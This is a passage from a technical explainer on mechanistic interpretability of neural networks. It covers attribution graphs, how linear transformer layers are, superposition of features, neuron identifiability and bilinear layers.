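- When they changed a feature's value in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences grew considerably over later layers, especially in the size of the effects.

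Frozen normalization may explain part of the difference in size. In the original model, making the stream larger also increases the divisor, which limits the effect of the change, but in the substitute the divisor stays the same.

Freezing the attention patterns also makes the method uninformative when the important computation happens in attention. For the "Aunt Sally" text, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not how it found the word that followed "Aunt". When the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter next to the correct option. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

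In other cases, the correction terms hide the explanation. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused, almost every active node on the scrambled words was a correction term, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library that makes such graphs for popular open-weight models, so other researchers can test the method.

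### Replacing a perceptron with its best linear fit

We can also replace a perceptron with the same affine map for every input and measure how much worse the model predicts. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) did this for six language models. For each layer, Balogh recorded the perceptron's inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and calculated the affine map that fit them best, with a small penalty on large weights. He then replaced only that layer's perceptron with the map and measured the change in perplexity on other text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and the loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave the actual next token.

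| Model | Parameters | Cheapest layer to replace | Most expensive layer to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | +1.6% | +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | +0.4% | +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 162 million | +8.6% | +118% |
| Pythia-410M | 405 million | +3.1% | +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 1 billion | +7.4% | +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | +1.9% | +513% |

Treating the first layer as linear harms Pythia-2.8B the most, while the effect is less than 4% for each of nine layers in the middle. The range for GPT-2 Medium excludes its first layer, where Balogh describes the damage as catastrophic. For the three smaller Pythia models, Balogh tested only five or six layers each, so other layers could fall outside the ranges in the table.

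Replacing several layers at once can raise perplexity by much more than the single-layer increases combined. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of the middle layers with a linear map raises perplexity by at most about 2.5%. If these increases simply multiplied, replacing 12 layers would raise perplexity by at most 34%, but replacing all 12 at once raised it by 246%. One likely reason is that Balogh fitted the maps to inputs from the intact model, while a later layer in the altered model receives different inputs.

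GPT-2 Medium's perplexity fell by 13.5% when four of its perceptrons were replaced with affine maps and the rest of the model was trained further, but it fell by 14.8% when the original design received the same amount of extra training. This difference is evidence against Balogh's further argument that the first model's improvement shows some of the nonlinearity was harmful. Perplexity fell by 17.3% in a version that could mix each affine map with the original perceptron, but that version still used the nonlinearity.

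### Other measurements of near-linearity

GPT-2 dates from 2019 and Pythia from 2023, and these models are all small by current standards. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) tested a few other models, also small, and calculated R², the share of the variance in a perceptron's output that the best affine map explains on new text. An R² of 1 means a perfect fit.

In the smallest version of GPT-2, R² was 0.996 in the third layer but only 0.22 in the ninth. Pythia-160M has the same width, depth and activation function, but its R² values were very different. In the second layer, for example, R² was 0.45 for Pythia and 0.95 for GPT-2. The architecture therefore doesn't determine how linear a layer becomes. In two perceptrons from TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters and gated layers, R² was only between 0.04 and 0.07.

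A high overall R² can also be misleading, because outputs with high variance dominate it. Suppose a layer has two outputs with variances of 100 and 1, and an affine map predicts the first perfectly and the second not at all. The overall R² is then 100/101, or about 0.99. Similarly, in GPT-2's third layer, the overall R² of 0.996 comes almost entirely from one direction, and the median R² for a single coordinate is only 0.16.

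A layer can look nearly linear by R² but not by perplexity, because a close fit doesn't guarantee a small effect on predictions. In the first layer of llama-160m, the affine map explained 96% of the variance, but replacing the perceptron with it raised perplexity by 76 points. Later layers apparently depend on the remaining 4%.

Earlier studies also had mixed results. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) found that linear maps left 30% to 60% of the variance in the outputs of the perceptrons in BERT, an older language model, unexplained. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev et al., 2024) reported a linearity score of 0.99 between the residual streams of successive layers, in models that included Llama 2 7B. But each layer adds only a small vector to the stream. If that vector is a tenth as long as the stream, copying the stream unchanged captures about 99% of the next layer's squared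 length, however nonlinear the addition is. When Razzhigaev and colleagues scored only what each layer added, the score fell significantly. They also found that the streams' scores fell gradually during pretraining.

None of these studies tests the strongest current models, and Whipp's result for TinyLlama is a reason not to assume their layers are nearly linear.

### The hypothesis that networks are almost linear inside

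The blog post *DL models are secretly linear* (2023) proposes that the representations inside neural networks are almost completely linear. If this is true, each property of the input corresponds to a direction in the network's internal vectors. We could then measure, strengthen or remove a property with simple linear operations. The post suggests that this might let us build internal lie detectors.

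The hypothesis is about how networks store information, not whether they compute linear functions. Suppose a hidden vector contains x₁, x₂ and their exclusive-or in separate coordinates. A linear map can read any of them, and changing one coordinate doesn't affect the others. But computing the exclusive-or from x₁ and x₂ requires a nonlinear function. A representation can therefore be perfectly linear even if the layers are strongly nonlinear. Neither the low R² values in TinyLlama nor the high values in GPT-2 show whether the hypothesis is true.

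Linear representations are plausible for two reasons. Later layers begin by applying linear maps, so they can most easily use information that a linear map can extract. Adding representations also lets a network combine familiar properties in new ways. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) provides some direct evidence from two older models, GPT-J and Llama-7b. In both, a single matrix, obtained by averaging derivatives over examples, modeled some relations between words, including changes in word form, almost as well as an affine map.

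Other evidence for the hypothesis is weaker than it looks. Researchers mostly search for directions, so they could miss information stored in other ways. Some theories describe very wide networks as nearly linear in their weights, but this doesn't make the networks linear in their inputs. For example, the function a·sin(x) is linear in the weight a but not in the input x. These theories also don't explain how networks learn useful internal representations, because the hidden neurons in them barely change during training.

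Whether a function is linear also depends on the coordinates. Squaring a positive number is nonlinear, but it doubles the number's logarithm, which is a linear operation. *Who Said Neural Networks Aren't Linear?* (Berman, Hallak and Shocher, 2025) builds networks on this principle by putting a matrix between two invertible neural networks, one that converts the input to new coordinates and one that converts the result back. An image generator built this way can combine hundreds of sampling steps into one, because a product of matrices is a single matrix. But these networks have this structure by design, so their success does not show that ordinary trained networks are linear in some hidden set of coordinates.

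### Rare inputs that need the nonlinearity

A small increase in average loss can include large increases at a few positions. A 2% increase in perplexity means that the average loss rises by about 0.02. The loss could rise by 0.02 at every position, which would hardly matter anywhere, or by 2 at one position in a hundred and not at all elsewhere. In the second case, the probability of the correct token at the affected position would fall to about a seventh of its original value.

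Balogh's measurements fall between these extremes. In a middle layer of GPT-2 Medium, replacing the perceptron increased the loss by 0.003 or less at half of all positions, but by at least 0.45 at one position in twenty. An increase of 0.45 reduces the probability of the correct token by more than a third. Razzhigaev and colleagues also found a long tail of errors in some layers of OPT-1.3B, and suggest that rare features on a few tokens may strongly influence the model's behavior.

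Balogh found no simple rule for predicting which inputs need the nonlinearity. A list of 221 tokens that seemed to need it in one set of Wikipedia articles was almost useless for another set. The correlation was only 0.04, and more than a quarter of the listed tokens that appeared in the second set did better with the affine map. Classifiers given the perceptron's full input were only slightly better than chance at identifying the positions where the affine map was safe. Using them to send 25% to 56% of positions through the affine map still raised perplexity by less than 1%, mainly because most positions were safe.

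## Why neurons are special directions and why features need not match them

If a network stores each feature of its input as a direction, the coordinate axes are the obvious directions to check first. Each axis in a hidden layer corresponds to one neuron, and the elementwise function treats these axes differently from all other directions. But training does not necessarily put one feature on each axis, and it cannot if the network uses more features than it has neurons.

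### Which changes of axes preserve the function

Suppose we multiply an input x by a matrix A and then by a matrix B, with nothing in between, so the output is BAx. If we replace A with RA and B with BR⁻¹, where R is a rotation, the output is still BR⁻¹RAx = BAx. The rotation changes the coordinates of the intermediate vector but not the function, so that vector's axes have no special meaning.

This no longer works with an elementwise function in the middle. For example, rotating the vector (1, −1) counterclockwise by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), and the same rotation then gives (0.71, 0.71).

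Few matrices give the same result whether they are applied before or after ReLU. Suppose M is an invertible matrix that does. ReLU doesn't change a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so it must not change the matching column of M either, which means M has no negative entries. Now take a vector with 1 in position i, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. If a row of M has the entries a and b in these positions, applying M first gives max(0, a − b) in that row, and applying ReLU first gives a. When a is positive, these are equal only if b is 0, so no row has more than one positive entry. Each row has at least one because M is invertible. M can therefore only reorder the coordinates and multiply them by positive numbers.

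*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) describes the corresponding changes to a network's weights. We can reorder the neurons of a hidden layer if we move their weights with them. We can also multiply a neuron's outgoing weights by a positive number if we divide its incoming weights and bias by the same number. In the XOR network, for example, the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) with output weight −2 can become ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) with output weight −1.

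Reordering works for every elementwise function, but rescaling works only for some. It fails for GELU, because GELU(2) is 1.95 while 2·GELU(1) is 1.68. With tanh, we can instead flip the signs of a neuron's bias and all the weights into and out of it, because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t).

### Preferred axes in the residual stream

A space has a privileged basis if something about the network makes its axes special. Hidden layers have one because of the elementwise function. Elhage and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the residual stream should not have one, ignoring the details of normalization, because every layer reads from and writes to it through matrices.

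Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates of the residual stream in large trained transformers reach values up to 20 times as large as those of any other coordinate. This contradicts the idea that features point in random directions, because even a large feature would then be spread thinly over all the coordinates.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in about 131,000 tokens. They also measured kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far larger than the rest. If features lie in random directions, kurtosis should be 3, as for a normal distribution. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but randomly rotating the same vectors brought it down to almost exactly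 3.

Extreme values don't require LayerNorm, whose mean and gains depend on the choice of axes. A model with a version of RMSNorm that treats all directions alike had just as many. Rotating the trained model's matrices barely changed its loss, so the finished model didn't depend on its axes. This is evidence against another possible cause, that rounding favors keeping large and small quantities on separate coordinates.

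The most informative experiment put fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers during training. When all layers shared one rotation, the kurtosis in the stream's own coordinates was close to 3, and the extreme values appeared in the rotated coordinates that the layers used. When every read and write had a different rotation, the extreme values almost disappeared. Both models learned as well as the original, so the model does not need the preferred axes. They seem to be a side effect of many layers training in the same coordinates.

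That left the optimizer, Adam, as the most likely cause. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 1), the first step is proportional to (1, 1). In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (1.41, 2.83), and Adam again steps along (1, 1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates. The direction of Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of axes, while plain gradient descent steps along (3, 1) in the original coordinates either way.

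The follow-up post *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* makes the same point for whole networks. If we rotate the parameters, train and then undo the rotation, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) gives the same model as training without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one. Caples, one of its authors, explains that features trained with SGD lie off the axes because SGD treats all directions alike and a random direction is very unlikely to lie on an axis, not because SGD pushes them away. Caples guesses that the preferred axes would persist if training switched from Adam to SGD partway through. It is still unclear exactly how Adam's step rule aligns features with the axes.

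### How far the function determines the weights

Reordering and rescaling neurons changes the weights of a ReLU network but not its function. If these were the only such changes, we could in principle recover the neurons from the function alone. According to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), Sussmann (1992) and Fefferman (1994) proved such results for tanh networks, whose symmetries are simple.

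ReLU networks can have further symmetries. For example,

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) = ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(−x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, the left side minus the right side is x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ + x₂) = 0, so the two sides are equal. But every neuron on the right has its weights reversed, and positive rescaling can't reverse weights. A neuron that always outputs zero is another exception, since small changes to its incoming weights have no effect. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) calls these exceptions hidden symmetries.

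*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves that if the input and all hidden layers have a width of at least two, there are weight settings that the network's function determines up to reordering and rescaling neurons. All sufficiently similar settings have the same property, so random starting weights have some chance of having it. Earlier theorems required either widths that never increase from layer to layer or layers wider than the input. Part of the proof rules out reversals like the one above. Reversing neurons in the last hidden layer adds an affine function to the output, and a condition on the weights ensures that this function is not zero. "Most" in the title refers to architectures, so the theorem does not imply that most trained networks have this property. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* and *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU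 Networks*, also from 2026, study the exceptions.

Several algorithms published since 2019 recover a network's weights by choosing inputs and observing the outputs. They search for points where the output's slope changes, because a neuron switches on or off there. In the XOR network, the slope changes by −2·(1, 1) at the boundary x₁ + x₂ = 1, so the incoming weights of the neuron that switches there must be a multiple of (1, 1). Finding the sign of that multiple takes more work, because ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t) change the slope by the same amount at t = 0.

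Where recovery succeeds, the neurons are a real part of the function rather than just one of many ways to write it down. But a neuron may respond to several unrelated things even when we know its weights exactly.

### Three features in two dimensions

A neuron that responds to unrelated properties is called polysemantic. This can happen even when a layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. In a layer with two neurons, if two features have perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes, both neurons respond to both features, although a rotation would separate them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues, who found that random starting weights can assign several features to the same neuron, and that training can leave them there.

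Superposition offers another explanation. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues studied it with a toy model that compresses a list of features f into a shorter vector Wf and then tries to reconstruct the list as

ReLU(WᵀWf + b).

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts W and the bias b to minimize the squared error.

Suppose there are three features and two dimensions. The best-separated directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −½, so an active feature also changes the readings of the other two. This is interference. With no bias, the model gives:

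| Active features | Stored vector | Readings before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| first and second | (0.5, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

ReLU removes all the interference when only one feature is active. When all three are equally active, the stored vector is the same as when none are, so no decoder could tell the two cases apart. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colors. If the three features are the amounts of red, green and blue, a dark red and a salmon pink can have the same two coordinates.

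With more features, some interference is positive, and ReLU removes it only with a negative bias. If five features are at the corners of a regular pentagon and one is active, its own reading is 1, its two neighbors read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81. A bias of −0.31 makes all the wrong readings zero or negative, so the output is 0.69 for the active feature and 0 for the rest. Larger weights can make up for the drop from 1 to 0.69.

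This fails if two features that are not neighbors are active together. Each then gets a value of only 0.19, while the inactive feature between them gets 0.62. After the bias and ReLU, only the inactive feature has a nonzero output. But if each feature is independently active 1% of the time, only about 2% of inputs with any active feature have more than one.

Sharing a dimension can therefore be better than leaving features out. Suppose two features each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the network stores their difference in one dimension. ReLU recovers both unless they are active together, so the total squared error averages 2p². Storing only one feature and treating the other as 0 gives an average error of p. For p = 1%, these errors are 0.0002 and 0.01. Shi and colleagues point out that a linear decoder can explain only half of each feature's variance here, however rare the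 features are. So a linear probe can miss a feature that the next layer can recover with a ReLU.

In the 2022 experiments, the trained models represented some features in their own dimensions, represented others in shared dimensions and left out the rest, depending on how rare and important each feature was. The directions of features that shared dimensions often formed opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons or tetrahedra.

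High-dimensional spaces can contain exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, but far fewer features can be active at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, with suitable directions in d dimensions, the toy model can identify any set of up to order √d active features. If the active features are random, it can identify up to order d/log n of them with high probability, where n is the total number of features.

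### Computing with shared neurons

A layer has to store features and also compute new ones from them. A standard test is to compute the logical AND of pairs of features that are each 0 or 1. One neuron can do this for one pair, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Computing the AND of every pair of 1,000 features this way takes 499,500 neurons.

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) use far fewer neurons when only a few inputs are active at once. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs and give it a bias of −1, so it turns on only when at least two of its inputs are active. To read the AND of a particular pair, they average the outputs of all the neurons connected to both inputs. If both are active, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If only one is active, a neuron turns on only if it is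 also connected to another active input, which is rare.

For a fixed number of active inputs and a fixed error, the number of neurons grows only like (log m)⁸, where m is the number of features. This result is informative only for very large m, since (log₂ m)⁸ is already about 25 billion for a million features. If the inputs are in superposition, the number of neurons grows roughly like √m.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit for a more demanding task. Their architecture must be able to compute any chosen list of M ANDs, in any order, when given the right weights. There are at least M! such lists, so the weights must contain on the order of M log M bits. In a network with a fixed number of layers, n neurons per layer and a fixed number of bits per weight, the weights hold on the order of n² bits. It follows that

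- n must be at least of order √(M log M), so n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, and
- a network they construct needs only on the order of √M·log M neurons, which is close to this minimum.

Ignoring constant factors, 1,000 neurons could compute about 100,000 ANDs. Storing M features takes only on the order of log M dimensions, exponentially fewer than computing them requires. The construction by Hänni and colleagues does not violate the limit, because it always computes the same complete set of ANDs, so its weights don't have to specify which ones to compute.

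Later work extended these results to other computations and made the constants precise. In October 2024, Apollo Research proposed a way to pack many small networks into a large one, but made a mistake in calculating how errors build up over several layers. *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrected it in June 2025. If the large network has width D, each small network has width d and at most z of them are active at once, the number that fit is roughly

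D²/(z²d²),

apart from constants and logarithms. With D = 10,000 and d = z = 10, this is 10,000 small networks, compared with 1,000 if each had its own neurons. The main source of error is that active networks leak small signals into inactive ones, whose weights are still there, and these signals return as noise in the next layer. The largest errors therefore first appear in the second layer, and experiments with only one layer miss them.

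In *The Ball and the Box* (October 2026), Li, Jiang and colleagues found sharp thresholds for how many dimensions a vector needs to let neurons read all pairwise ANDs from it. They give each of m features a random direction, make k of the features active and use a separate threshold neuron to read each AND. The neuron adds the readings of its two features, so without interference the sum is 0, 1 or 2. A cutoff closer to 2 works better than the midpoint of 1.5 because far more pairs have one active feature than two. The table shows the number of dimensions needed, first as a multiple of k·ln m when ln k is much smaller than ln m, and then from the fuller formulas for 20 active features out of a million.

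| Threshold | Requirement | Multiple of k·ln m | Dimensions for 20 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | average number of errors near 0 | 16 | about 5,400 |
| 1.5 | almost always no errors | 8 | about 4,700 |
| optimized | average number of errors near 0 | 4 | about 3,400 |
| optimized | almost always no errors | 2 | about 3,200 |

Keeping the average error low is harder because a bad reading, though rare, can spoil many ANDs at once. These thresholds count only the dimensions of the stored vector. Each AND that the network uses still needs its own output neuron, and a million features have about 500 billion pairs.

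### Whether training finds these solutions

Shi and colleagues describe a dispute that shows how hard it is to tell whether a trained network computes in superposition. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features, and the network beat a baseline that computed 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then found that the task also contained a linear mixture of the features. When they removed the mixture, the network no longer beat the baseline.

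Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) also removed the mixture and trained with different measures of error. With squared error, the network again handled half of the features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which weights large errors more heavily, it handled all 100. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's activation pattern to another feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. Training can therefore produce shared computation, at least in a small network with a suitable measure of error.

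Being able to read a computed feature is weaker evidence. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes the AND of every pair of input features readable. To read one, we add the outputs of the neurons where the two features have weights of the same sign, subtract the outputs of the others and rescale the result. So a probe can find an AND that the rest of the network never uses.

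### Objections to features as directions

Some features do not seem to be single directions. Shi and colleagues cite language-model studies in which a concept spans several dimensions or a quantity varies along a curve. These studies are evidence against the claim that every feature is a direction, but not against superposition more generally. In Apollo Research's construction, each small network occupies a subspace with several dimensions and can represent information there in any way, including nonlinearly. Ivanitskiy and colleagues add that methods based on sparse combinations of directions can still find the local structure of more complicated features.

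A more serious objection is that the features researchers find may depend on how they look for them. Sparse autoencoders can split one feature into several. According to Shi and colleagues, autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. Examples that strongly activate a random direction share a recognizable theme about as often as those that strongly activate a neuron.

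Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) offer a partial reply in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*. They took 40 published matrices of feature directions, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from a model's perceptrons, and calculated how much interference remains with the best linear readout. Random directions came within 0.05% of the theoretical minimum, while the published matrices exceeded it by 0.55% to 20%. When they trained autoencoders on a copy of a model with random weights, the excess was only 0.38% to 0.65% in all ten layers they compared. They conclude that the larger excess reflects what the original model learned and not just the method of fitting an autoencoder. But the excess is a property of a whole set of directions, so it does not show that the model uses any particular one as a feature.

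## Layers that multiply and have no elementwise nonlinearity

Elementwise functions make a hidden layer's weights hard to analyze. If we remove the elementwise function from a gated layer and keep the multiplication, the layer is still nonlinear, but each output is a quadratic polynomial whose coefficients we can calculate from the weights. In small models, this change reduces accuracy only slightly, and it lets researchers see what a layer responds to without running it on any data. The main drawbacks are that polynomials can grow very quickly and that current models rarely use such layers.

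### A layer as a table of coefficients

A bilinear layer computes

f(x) = P[(Wx) ⊙ (Vx)].

Each hidden coordinate is a product of two weighted sums, (w·x)(v·x), where w and v are matching rows of W and V. Expanding the product gives the term xᵢxⱼ the coefficient wᵢvⱼ. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the table of these coefficients an interaction matrix. Each output of the layer has one too, because it is a weighted sum of the hidden coordinates. Stacking the matrices for all outputs gives a tensor with three indices,

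Bₖᵢⱼ = Pₖ₁W₁ᵢV₁ⱼ + Pₖ₂W₂ᵢV₂ⱼ + …,

and output k is the sum of Bₖᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over all i and j.

Since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, only the sum of their two coefficients matters. We can replace both coefficients with their average, which makes each interaction matrix symmetric and doesn't change the output. The function then determines the tensor, because two polynomials that agree everywhere have the same coefficients. It doesn't determine W and V, since we can double w and halve v without changing the function.

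Biases add linear and constant terms to a bilinear layer's output. Without them, the layer gives the same output for x and −x. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) trained such layers to find the position of the second-highest of four numbers. Reversing all the signs makes the third-highest number the second-highest, so the layer can be right for at most one of x and −x. Accuracy stayed at about 50% for five input distributions symmetric around zero, but exceeded 90% for three that are not.

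### Exclusive-or as a difference of squares

If −1 stands for true and 1 for false, the product x₁x₂ is exclusive-or, because it equals −1 when exactly one input is −1. A single hidden coordinate with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) computes it. The interaction matrix has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and its symmetric version, Q, has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0).

An eigenvector of a matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix sends to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is the multiplier. Q sends (1, 1) to (½, ½) and (1, −1) to (−½, ½), so these vectors have the eigenvalues ½ and −½. Every symmetric matrix has a complete set of perpendicular eigenvectors. If we scale them to length 1, they turn the polynomial into a weighted sum of squares. In this case,

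x₁x₂ = ½·((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½·((x₁ − x₂)/√2)².

| x₁ | x₂ | First term | Second term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The first term detects that the inputs agree, and the second detects that they differ. Because of the squares, each term keeps the same value when both inputs change sign. If one input is 1 and the other is 0, the terms are ¼ and −¼, which cancel.

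### Reading image classifiers from their weights

Pearce and colleagues trained classifiers with one bilinear layer on images of clothing and handwritten digits. For each class, they used that class's output weights to combine the interaction matrices, then displayed the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix as images. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large. For the digit 5, the two most important positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two detect the bottom of the digit. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%.

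Pearce and colleagues also tried a task with a known answer, in which the classifier had to output "true" if an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or its photographic negative. The weights had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector computed the required similarity. The task came from a public challenge whose earlier solvers had needed the training data. However, the original network was not bilinear, so Pearce and colleagues had to train their own.

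The researchers also used the eigenvectors to construct adversarial examples, which are altered inputs that cause mistakes. Adding an eigenvector for the digit 3 to an image can also activate eigenvectors for other digits, because eigenvectors of different matrices need not be perpendicular. The researchers therefore used a pseudoinverse to find a pattern whose dot product is 1 with the chosen eigenvector and 0 with the others in a set. For example, if the eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the pattern for the first is (1, −0.75).

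The pattern for 3 doesn't look like a 3, but adding it to images lowered accuracy much more than adding a shuffled version did, and it made the classifier label images as 3 more often. In a model trained without random noise in its inputs, the eigenvectors gave weight to pixels near the edge that digits rarely use. Adding a pattern limited to those pixels also made that model misclassify images, which confirms that the eigenvectors had revealed overfitting.

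### Negation in a language model

Pearce and colleagues then studied a six-layer transformer with bilinear layers and 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in the inputs and outputs of its bilinear layers. One output feature promotes positive words such as "good". It turns on when two input features are active together, one for negation ("not", "never") and one that promotes negative words such as "bad".

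The interaction matrix for this output has two unusually large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, much like the exclusive-or example. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. Adding the negation feature strongly activates the positive eigenvector. Together, the two eigenvectors predict the output feature's value with a correlation of 0.66.

Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example, but most output features in three language models were also fairly simple. When a feature was active, two eigenvectors usually predicted its value with a correlation above 0.75. However, the correlation depends on the autoencoder. In one model, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average from 0.17 to 0.59 but barely changed the reconstruction error.

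Eigenvectors can also mix features that are in superposition. Suppose an output is (f·x)² + (g·x)², with f = (1, 0) and g = (0.6, 0.8). The eigenvectors must be perpendicular, but f and g are not, so the eigenvectors point along f + g and f − g, and each combines the two features. Pearce and colleagues suggest that sparse decompositions of the tensor could avoid this problem.

### Removing one function without damaging another

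Multiplication may also make networks easier to edit. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (Nema, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares bilinear and ReLU networks trained to compute the sum of two functions. The first function multiplies coordinates from groups 1 and 2 of the input, and the second multiplies coordinates from groups 2 and 3. In the bilinear network, each active neuron specialized in one function, so the researchers could delete nearly all of the first function and keep more than 90% of the second. In the ReLU network, most neurons responded to all three groups, and deleting one function damaged the other.

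The test favors bilinear layers because its target functions were bilinear. Nema and colleagues don't propose these layers as a universal replacement. In some of their other tests, ordinary gated layers such as SwiGLU had similar advantages.

### The cost in accuracy

Pearce and colleagues compared three versions of the six-layer story model. The table shows the loss, where lower is better.

| Training budget | Bilinear | ReLU gate | SwiGLU |
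|---|---|---|---|
| same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU needed 6% less data to reach the bilinear model's final loss, but the bilinear layers ran faster.

They also converted an existing model, TinyLlama, whose gate is t·sigmoid(βt) with β = 1. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always ½, so the gate becomes t/2 and the layer is bilinear. They gradually lowered β to 0 over 120 million tokens, then trained for another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy with the same extra training and an unchanged gate, or about 5% higher perplexity. Whipp found that two of TinyLlama's perceptrons are far from linear, so even such layers can have good quadratic substitutes if the model can adapt to them.

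The largest language models in these comparisons that also replace softmax have about 500 million parameters. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, found that these models needed about 4% more data than a standard transformer to reach the same loss. Replacing SwiGLU with bilinear layers made almost no difference, so most of the extra data was needed because of the change to attention. Smaller models did much worse, possibly because Riggs started from settings tuned for standard attention at that size. Riggs estimates that the new attention is somewhere between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax. All of these experiments used models far smaller than the current leading ones.

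### Stacking layers and replacing softmax

If one bilinear layer computes x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, the next can multiply them to get x₁x₂x₃x₄. Each layer doubles the maximum degree, so L layers give polynomials of degree up to 2ᴸ.

The number of coefficients grows very quickly with depth. With 512 inputs and three layers, the full tensor has 512⁸, or about 5 × 10²¹, entries for each output. But if each layer has 512 outputs and a hidden width of 2,048, all the weight matrices together have only 9.4 million entries. We can therefore store the large tensor as a tensor network, a set of small tensors with rules for which indices to multiply and sum over. For stacked bilinear layers, the network is a tree. Each layer's tensor has two inputs, which connect to two copies of the previous layer's tensor or, in the first layer, to two copies of x. We only need to store one copy of each layer's tensor.

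Attention fits the same scheme if we replace softmax. In bilinear attention, each head computes two scores for every pair of positions, with separate queries and keys, and uses their product as the weight. A head with a single score as the weight is a cubic polynomial, and the second score raises the degree to 5. In the earlier two-position example, the dot products were 2 and 1. If both scores equal these dot products, the weights are 4 and 1. The output (without the constant factor) is 4·(2, 2) + 1·(3, 2) = (11, 10), and doubling the inputs multiplies it by 2⁵ = 32.

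Riggs points out that bilinear attention can avoid calculating the full table of weights, so the amount of computation can grow linearly with sequence length instead of quadratically. But it can produce fewer attention patterns than softmax attention. If queries have m coordinates, the table of weights has rank at most m², while a softmax table can have full rank.

### Measuring whether two networks compute the same function

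Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the polynomial form to compare networks. Their tensor similarity is

average of f(x)·g(x) / √(average of ‖f(x)‖² × average of ‖g(x)‖²),

where the averages are over inputs whose coordinates are independent standard normal variables. For f = x₁x₂ and g = x₁x₂ + x₁², the three averages are 1, 1 and 4, so the similarity is ½. It would be 1 for x₁x₂ and 5x₁x₂, and −1 for x₁x₂ and −x₁x₂.

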